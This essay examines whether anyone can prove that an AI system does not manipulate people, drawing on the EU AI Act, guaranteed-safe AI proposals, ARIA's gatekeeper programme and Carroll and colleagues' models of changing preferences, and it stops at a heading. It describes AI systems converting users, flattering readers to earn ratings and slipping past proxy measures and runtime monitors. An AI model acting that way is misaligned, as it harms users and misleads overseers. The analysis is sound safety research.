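# Verifying that an AI system does not manipulate people: why it takes a model of the human, and whether any model is good enough

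## Why does checking a ban on manipulation require a model of people?

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences what they believe, want or do by getting around their ability to reason. A shopping chatbot manipulates a customer if it invents a deadline to hurry them, but not if it only sets out the price and the alternatives. AI systems now talk to people about money, health and politics, and both lawmakers and developers have begun to treat manipulation as a hazard to control. The European Union banned some forms of it in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind measures manipulation in its models.

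In experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes one study in which people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to AI systems, compared with 9 points after talking to other people. There is much less evidence from everyday use.

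A developer could test a system for manipulation, but the tests might miss something. A more ambitious developer would want to prove, before release, that the system will follow a rule against manipulation. If the rule concerns only what the system says, the developer needs to examine only the system, but if it concerns what happens to people, the developer also needs a formal description of how people react. The proof is then no more reliable than that description.

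### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion instead uses threats and other incentives that hardly anyone could refuse. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but a system can also manipulate someone by playing on their emotions without lying.

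Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good science about exercise and also shames the client's body. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Whether an argument is manipulative also depends on the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues regard a sound argument as manipulation in disguise if it is in technical language the listener cannot follow. The same paragraph can therefore be rational persuasion for an accountant and manipulation for the accountant's client.

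Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or behaviour, such as lost savings or an injury. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always causes process harm, but causes outcome harm only if the attempt works and the change goes against the person's interests.

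Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. In another of their examples, a system persuades its users to count calories. One user reaches a healthy weight, but another, who was already underweight, loses more weight.

### Rules about outputs and rules about effects

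An output-level rule, such as "never claim to be human" or "never promise a guaranteed return on an investment", limits what a system says or does. Anyone with a transcript can check it without predicting how people will react. An effect-based specification limits what happens to people, for instance how far their beliefs or preferences may move. A transcript is only part of the evidence needed to check it, because the effect also depends on the person who read it.

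The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends largely on a system's effects on people. Article 5(1)(a), in the text published online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with the aim or result of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". It must also happen in a manner that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require special techniques or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, but distorted behaviour and actual or likely harm remain part of the test.

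The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* split Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, and the ban applies only when a case meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
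4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the techniques through the distorted behaviour to the harm. An inspector might judge the second condition, the use of such techniques, from the system's outputs. The fourth condition, harm, always concerns what happens to people. So does the third, distorted behaviour, unless the inspector can show that distortion was the objective.

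Two of the Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on a system's effects. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because significant harm is unlikely. A well-being chatbot that is less obviously covert, but exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water, is banned if some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and come to serious harm. This holds even if the provider intended none of it.

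The Commission interprets the ban as applying even before any harm occurs, provided the effects are likely on an objective assessment of the circumstances and the available science. A provider who wants to know before launch whether a product is legal therefore has to forecast how its users will behave. A wrong forecast can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

A 2026 EU amendment to the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. Checking for child sexual abuse material mostly means looking at what the system produces. Unlike checking for manipulation, it doesn't require predicting how a viewer will respond.

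Akbulut and colleagues point out that outcome-based definitions are hard to apply before release, because testers can reliably capture only the model's behaviour at that stage, while the law is mainly about outcomes. This gap would not matter much if behaviour predicted outcomes well. To test whether it does, they measured propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much people change as a result. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Their efficacy measure also includes changes caused by honest arguments, so it does not isolate successful manipulation. Still, the result is evidence against using a tally of manipulative sentences in place of a limit on effects.

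### What a proof has to contain

Engineers in software and aviation sometimes prove that a system will behave safely instead of relying on tests alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this practice to AI and names three components that such a guarantee needs. A simple example is a drone that must stay inside a fence.

The specification states precisely what is acceptable, here that the drone never crosses the fence. The world model describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how its actions change them, here how the drone moves when its motors turn and the wind blows. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specifying behaviour,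 building systems that are guaranteed to meet a specification, and verifying that they do as separate open problems, and it includes world models with formal guarantees among the methods to develop.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. It therefore cannot check a rule about outcomes. In the calorie example, suppose the system gives both users identical advice in reply to identical questions. A procedure that looks only at questions and answers must return the same verdict for both conversations. But the advice helped one user and harmed the other, so under a rule against harm, that verdict is wrong for one of them.

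Adding the user's weight to the input would make the two conversations look different, but somebody would still have to supply the claim that an underweight person who receives this advice is likely to be harmed. That claim is a crude human model, where a human model is a formal description of how a person's beliefs, preferences or choices change in response to what the system does. The developer could instead forbid calorie advice altogether. This output-level rule would be easy to check, but the user whom the advice would have helped would go without it.

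Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They argue that formalising this rule robustly requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box, and even a perfect reading would not show whether the beliefs were true.

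Testing the system on volunteers also requires assumptions about people. To apply the results to next year's users, a developer has to assume that they will react as the volunteers did. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model has the advantage of making those beliefs explicit.

### A saver, two funds and a limit on belief

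A small example makes the dependence on the human model exact. The numbers are invented, and the same example returns in later sections.

An AI assistant advises a saver on whether fund A or fund B is better. The saver starts with no idea, so their belief that A is better is 0.5. The assistant then sends up to three messages, each favouring A. The specification is a toy rule that the saver's belief in A must not exceed 0.9.

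The strength of each message is its likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the message is if A is better than if it is not. Here L is 2. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.5 is odds of 1, and the limit of 0.9 is odds of 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds by L for each message, provided that each message is a separate piece of evidence.

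Real people may react more or less strongly than that. The example captures this with one number, the saver's responsiveness, c, which acts as an exponent on L. A saver with c = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly, and a larger c means over-reaction. Starting from odds of 1, the odds after n messages are

odds = L^(c × n)

and the belief is the odds divided by one plus the odds. With L = 2, the two savers below read identical messages.

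| Messages read | Belief in A, c = 1 | Belief in A, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.958 |

For the Bayesian saver, the odds after three messages are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is a belief of 0.889. This is under the limit, so the assistant passes. For the saver with c = 1.5, each message multiplies the odds by about 2.83. Three messages bring the odds to about 22.6 and the belief to 0.958, so the same assistant fails because the belief is over the limit.

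The odds stay at or below 9 only while c × n is at most 3.17, because 2 to the power of 3.17 is about 9. With three messages, c can be at most about 1.06, so even a slight over-reaction by the saver can break the rule. A fourth message would raise even the Bayesian saver's probability to 0.941.

The assistant's messages and the specification were the same in both cases, and only the human model changed. The claim "This assistant is safe" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of saver, the starting belief and the number of messages. If a developer proves the rule for c = 1 and a real customer has c = 1.5, the proof is still correct, but the customer ends up at 0.958.

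The Commission's guidelines involve the same choice, though in words instead of numbers. When a system affects a group, authorities should ask whether it is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in that group, a benchmark taken from EU consumer law. There, the average person is someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, not a statistical average, and courts use their own judgement about how such a person would typically react. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions. Where the average is hard to apply, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised or falls on a vulnerable group, authorities may look at specific individuals instead. In the savings example, an authority would clear the assistant if it pictured the Bayesian saver, but not if it pictured the more responsive one.

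The toy rule has another weakness, which a better value of c would not fix. It limits the size of a change in belief, whether or not the change is manipulative. Suppose fund A really is better, and the three messages accurately report its lower fees, longer record and smaller losses. The saver with c = 1.5 has then heard only good reasons and moved towards the truth, but the assistant fails. Now suppose the assistant instead sends one fabricated message, which the saver takes to be as strong as one of the accurate reports. The belief stops at 0.739 and the assistant passes. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the accurate reports rational persuasion and the fabrication manipulation, so the toy rule gets both cases wrong. A better specification would have to compare the saver's belief with a reference path, meaning how the belief would have developed without the influence in question. Article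 5 contains a comparison of this sort in the words "would not have otherwise taken".

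## How do proposals for guaranteed-safe AI deal with human behaviour?

The savings example represented a person by a single number, c. A real assistant would need a better human model. Work on guaranteed-safe AI is relevant here because many of the systems its proponents hope to certify operate around people. They doubt that anyone can build a human model that is accurate and that people can also read and check. They suggest covering many possible reactions at once and accepting weaker models wherever people are involved. One leading defender of the approach considers it a poor fit for chatbots.

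### What the framework asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it. They also require the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must deliver a proof, a bound or something comparable, such as an estimate that provably approaches the right value as computation increases. The world model must include every potential future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't.

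The definition's condition on the world model can require the model to include people. If the safety specification limits the saver's belief, a world model that leaves out the saver does not meet the definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below adds invented examples of what each level could mean for a model of a human.

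| Level | World model | What it could look like for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A chatbot trained on conversations, with no stated view of how users react |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that plays the user |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that humans made | A system that proposes theories of persuasion, checked against published ones |
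| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The formula with c, after psychologists have examined it |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the saver derived from the physics of the brain |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "Never claim to be human", which a system obeys or breaks whatever the reader does |

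A level 4 model of a person is far out of reach. Level 5 is achievable for some output-level rules, which is a large part of their appeal, but not for a limit on belief, because some possible worlds contain a saver who believes anything. An effect-based specification must therefore rely on levels 1 to 3. These are hard to reach even outside psychology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as still challenging to construct.

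### Sets of possible people

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour. They call it "dubious" to presuppose an interpretable and highly accurate model of it, and add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A program that could predict what a person would write in any situation could do any job the person does by writing, so the developer would have to build and trust one general AI to check another.

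The proposals handle human behaviour with nondeterministic models, which list a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system meets the specification for every behaviour in the set. For the saver, the developer might assume only that c lies between 1 and 1.5. Two messages pass, because even the most responsive saver in the set ends at 0.889, but three fail, because that saver reaches 0.958.

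The set is easy to read and to argue about, although it predicts very little about any one saver. It also spares the developer from inventing probabilities. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives this as the main reason for using nondeterminism, because some spaces of possibilities have neither probabilities nor a natural way to assign them. But a set wide enough to include everybody may rule out almost everything the system could say.

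Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that one guarantee can mix levels. A developer might model a machine's sensors with the rigour of level 5 and its interactions with society much more loosely. This seems reasonable for a self-driving car, where much of the safety case concerns brakes, sensors and road geometry. It helps much less with manipulation, because the specification is about the loosely modelled part.

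Of the eight worked examples in their paper, only the self-driving car has a world model that includes people's behaviour and preferences. The medical-diagnosis agent's world model covers the human body and environmental factors, but not how a patient reacts to a diagnosis.

### The cost of an imperfect model

Some critics argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for any guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account, and they offer a simple formula. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

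(1 − ε)^n

The floor drops quickly as the steps add up.

| Chance of model error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If the model's chance of error at each step, ε, is one in a thousand, the assurance after 1,000 steps is about 37%. This is a lower bound, since the model can be wrong at some step without the system breaking the rule, but it is too low to certify a product. To keep it at 95% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00005, or one error in 20,000 steps. If each message counts as a step, someone who sends a chatbot ten messages a day reaches 1,000 steps in a little over three months.

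The formula needs a trustworthy value of ε, which is hard to obtain for human behaviour. The Bayesian model is wrong about a saver with c = 1.5 at every message, rather than once in a thousand messages. An error rate averaged over all savers hides this, so the guarantee fails for the people who most need it. If an assistant chooses its messages for their effect, an ε measured in ordinary conversations could also be too low, because the most effective messages may be the ones whose effect the model underestimates.

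### Harm, proxies and hidden preferences

Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague as well as hard to predict, since people sometimes disagree about whether someone was harmed. They sketch a formal definition in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, the normal level for the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. In the calorie example, suppose the default is 0.7, and the underweight user ends at 0.4 after the advice but would have stayed at 0.7 without it. The advice then harmed the user. Both the 0.4 and the 0.7 without the advice have to come from a human model, and somebody has to choose the default. They treat the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that filling it in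 for a complex world model would be a challenge.

A developer might prefer a proxy, meaning something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep down the number of users who report feeling pressured. That number may track manipulation quite well in ordinary conditions, but under training the assistant could lower it by pressuring people less or by pressuring them in ways they do not notice. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for a system that is good at planning.

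The system could also learn what the person wants. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the interaction as a game in which the human and the AI share a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that only the human knows. The AI does well only if it pays attention to the human, so good play includes asking, teaching and taking correction. A verifier could then try to prove that the AI benefits the human within the game.

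The game still needs a model of the human, because the AI has to infer preferences from behaviour and so must assume how the two are related. A saver who keeps choosing fund B may dislike risk, or B may just be at the top of the list. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot settle such questions, even in unlimited quantity, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to the assumption chosen. The game also starts with a human who already has a reward function, so it offers no obvious way to judge a system that manipulates people by changing what they want.

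### Objections, and whether the replies work for minds

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, and Andrew Dickson have made the best-known objections. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to reason about. He also argued that a world model only turns the problem of showing that a system is safe into the problem of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather list specific threats and ask whether each one is real. He doubted that "tool" AI can be a harmless substitute for agents, because anyone can repeatedly ask a tool which action is best and have a robot carry out the answers.

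Nora Ammann, who had helped run the British programme from the start, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She quotes Dickson as saying that proofs will cover only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed. He adds that a useful model needs detailed data about the current state of the world, that guarantees will at best cover short periods, and that AI helps most with proving, while the hardest work is modelling and specification.

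Ammann's answer about weights applies unchanged to people. The approach checks what a large AI model proposes to do against a separate, much smaller world model, and does not try to prove anything about the inside of the AI model. The savings example worked this way because nothing in it depended on how the assistant produced its messages.

Her main reply on world models is that they must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is imprecise, but it can be true and may be all a safety proof needs. Her most ambitious example concerns viruses. Predicting the full course of an infection is hopeless, but she argues that to guarantee a virus will not infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and rule out entry. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies,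 because over-approximation usually excludes some acceptable cases.

This reply applies to minds in principle, but not yet in practice. The virus argument relies on a virus having to enter a cell and on a finite list of proteins that might let it in. Psychology has no comparable list of ways to change a belief, and no known law sets an upper bound on c. Predicting that the saver's belief will end up somewhere between 0 and 1 is sound but useless. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. That seems too strong for power grids, but for persuasion the burden of proof is on those who defend the claim. Another commenter asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The reply proposed a cap on how much information the AI may pass to a person, which limits the channel but does little to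 model the person's mind.

Ammann also relies on runtime monitors, which compare incoming data with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious backup when the two diverge. Her example is a table-tennis robot trained in an imperfect simulation. A camera can track the ball, but nobody can observe a person's beliefs in the same way, and someone who has been successfully manipulated may report that all is well. The backup is also weaker, because an assistant can stop talking but that does not return the saver to 0.5.

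On time horizons, she answers that short guarantees are still valuable if the system must pass verification again before it continues. This requires the verifier to know the state from which each new period starts. Suppose a developer proves that three messages are safe for a Bayesian saver who starts at 0.5, and the saver returns the next day for three more. The proof is valid for each conversation taken alone, but the saver starts the second one at 0.889 and ends it at 0.985.

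Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less conclusive for manipulation than it seems, because a manipulator can use a model that no human understands and can benefit from succeeding with only one person in fifty. A guarantee has to rest on a model that people can trust, and it has to hold for all fifty.

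Ammann writes that the guaranteed-safe approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and free of chaotic dynamics. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over large numbers of people. She also does not think it is promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

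Hatfield-Dodds complained in the same comment that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and AI in general when asked why it matters. The complaint is partly justified here. Ammann lists the ability to model and exploit human psychology among the reasons why an advanced AI might become unsafe to talk to. She proposes containing the AI so that people receive only outputs that have passed the verifier, and in the strictest version only answers that are provably the sole correct ones. This could protect people from a manipulative AI, but it avoids open conversation rather than certifying that it is safe.

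### What ARIA chose to fund

Safeguarded AI, the £59m programme that Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction. In its 2024 thesis, Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The thesis says early applications should be in areas where there is a solid scientific consensus, the relevant quantities can be measured in enough detail, and small differences in starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Persuading an individual seems to fail at least the first two conditions.

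The thesis also gives, as an example specification, an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The current version keeps this comparison with a "do-nothing counterfactual". The comparison works well enough for a machine that can be left switched off, but an adviser's silence also has effects, because a saver who gets no answer may ask a friend, consult another chatbot or buy whatever an advertisement recommends. Checking the specification would take two predictions about the saver, one with the adviser's messages and one without.

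In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Under Ammann's May 2026 thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, the £18m set aside for that work goes instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The first area of application is now cybersecurity, where the approach has worked before. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

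ARIA dropped another plan that mattered more for manipulation. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications strand was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now says events have proved this wrong. People talk to powerful models directly, with no such gatekeeper in between. The 2026 thesis lists many possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to epidemiology and hospital triage, but no chatbots or recommender systems.

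### When proofs become cheap

Proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this and bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Using AI to find proofs is economically attractive because nobody has to trust the AI. A small, well-understood program checks each step and rejects any faulty proof.

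No such program can check whether the proof is about the right thing. Making the proof for the Bayesian saver easier to produce would still not help a customer with c = 1.5. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully. For a rule about manipulation, the main assumption is the human model.

AI can help to write both specifications and proofs, but it is less dependable at writing specifications. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on specifying and verifying the behaviour of AI agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language kept the meaning. A checker would still accept a valid proof about a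 mistranslated description. "Do not manipulate the user" is presumably harder to translate than a planning problem, because people do not agree on what it means. The ARIA programme funds some work on specification, including ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks. Such deliberation could help to decide whether the saver's limit should be 0.9, but it could not establish what c is.

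### Forecasting the user with a learned predictor

If experts cannot write down a good human model, a machine might learn one. The 2026 work closest to this is Scientist AI, a line of research associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a formal safety argument that a Predictor, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own, can honestly forecast agents, their actions and the consequences without choosing its outputs to bring anything about. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how a developer could use it as a guardrail. Before an AI agent takes a consequential action, such as installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the action goes ahead only if the estimates meet preset thresholds.

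The same arrangement could in principle screen messages to people by forecasting the user's reaction along with other consequences. The Predictor would then serve as the model of the human. Its honesty would address one serious worry, that a powerful model might skew its forecasts to bring about a particular result. But how well it predicts a particular reader would still depend on what the training data contain about people like that reader.

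*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned world models that a verifier can analyse and whose error researchers can measure. The (1 − ε)^n formula requires an error figure of this sort, but measuring it for a model of people means influencing many people and recording what happens.

A forecast can be calibrated on average and still be far too low for some people. Suppose the Predictor gives a 2% chance that a message will push a saver past the limit, and 2% of savers do go past it. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold lets the message through. But if the savers who go past the limit are the ones with a high c, the message was close to certain to push them over.

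## Which changes in a person should count as a violation?

Even with a perfect model of how each user's beliefs and preferences would respond to each message, a verifier would still need a rule that separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. A maths teacher, a therapist and a cult recruiter all change what people want, and the size of each change does not determine which to forbid. The rule also needs a reference path for the person's beliefs and preferences, against which to measure change.

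### A model in which preferences can move

Engineers often describe an AI system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It lists the situations that can arise and the actions available, gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and scores every step with a reward function. The reward function stands for what people want, and it never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

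M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability that the world moves to a new state and the person to a new cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
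- R_θ is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

T and the scores R_θ together make up a human model, and a perfect predictor would supply both. But a person in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another, as a sober person can judge what they do when drunk. One step can therefore have several scores, and the five parts don't determine which one counts.

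Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the scores of every cognitive state the person could reach. Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two possible Bobs score each step as follows.

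| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one, so no policy is best for both.

The numbers alone do not justify siding with natural Bob, as most people would. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she has exercised and feels energised. Many people would side with energised Diana, although someone who cares about her autonomy might not. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

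Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the description of Bob is incomplete and that a fuller one would reveal the difference, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information from people and include it in the scores. Making the cognitive state part of the state of the world and keeping one ordinary reward function doesn't help either, because the designer must still choose which of the person's selves scores each step. After that choice, the problem can be written as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states record the whole history, and a verifier can work on it.

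### Eight answers to whose preferences count

The obvious choice is to have Bob score each step as the person he is at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If the system always shows conspiracy content, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores every later step at +100. If the system does nothing, Bob scores every step at +10.

| Steps | Total if it always shows the content | Total if it does nothing |
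|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, even though his initial self objects. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time optimise something close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob is better off converted if the scores are right, but this assumes that both Bobs score on the same scale. If natural Bob knew how the system would use his answers, he could change his −100 to −10,000, and influenced Bob could raise his own score in response. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which real-time reward goes against the preferences of both selves. One self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the other scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the system influences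 the person anyway because the second self scores both options higher.

Using only the person's initial preferences removes that incentive but creates another problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to convert him again if he drifts back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relying on initial preferences can also lead the system to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet.

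Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment in all.

| Notion | Whose scores count | What it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self, at each step | Changing people so that they give higher scores | Converts Bob once the plan covers three steps |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Any change that the changed person approves of | Converts Bob even in a single step |
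| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Whatever the person wanted at the start | Locks in a converted Bob and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would probably have had without the system | Serving the person's own development | Cannot improve on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, while preferences develop as they would have without the system | Help that leaves preferences on their own course | Forbids a tutor to awaken an interest, and often leaves only inaction |
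| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Immediate satisfaction | Chooses clickbait and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Whatever that self wants | The designer may pick badly, and serving the chosen self can still turn the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach | Policies that every self scores at least as high as inaction | Leaves Diana on the couch, and often permits only inaction |

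ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and UD stands for unambiguous desirability, the condition in the third column. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must pick one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a good judgement by flattering the reader or hiding information, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

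These toy examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often. All eight either allow some influence that seems wrong or forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues already assume full knowledge of the person's preferences and how they change, so better prediction would not remove the difficulty.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Since converting Bob pays only from the third step, a developer might make the system plan just one or two steps ahead. Researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter horizon, the number of future steps a system takes into account, makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon matters in three ways:

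1. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps.
2. It gives the system more time to recover the cost of influencing someone, as it did with Bob.
3. It also brings later costs of influence into the calculation. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users distrust the recommendations, so it can be the best choice for a system that looks one step ahead and a bad one for a system that looks further. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

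They prove a general result for real-time reward in processes with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back after the change. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. For a version of Bob who cannot recover, the average is 100 after the change and 10 without it.

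The incentive to influence a person can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In one constructed example, the system takes two steps, scored at −10 each, to change the person, who then scores the next step at 9 and each later step one point lower. Leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. The influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, scores less in total than leaving the person alone at horizons of 2 to 5, scores more at 6 to 15, and scores less again from 16. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the system an incentive for some slower influence, such as encouraging addiction. So a limit on the horizon cannot replace a rule about which changes to allow.

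### Changed compared with what?

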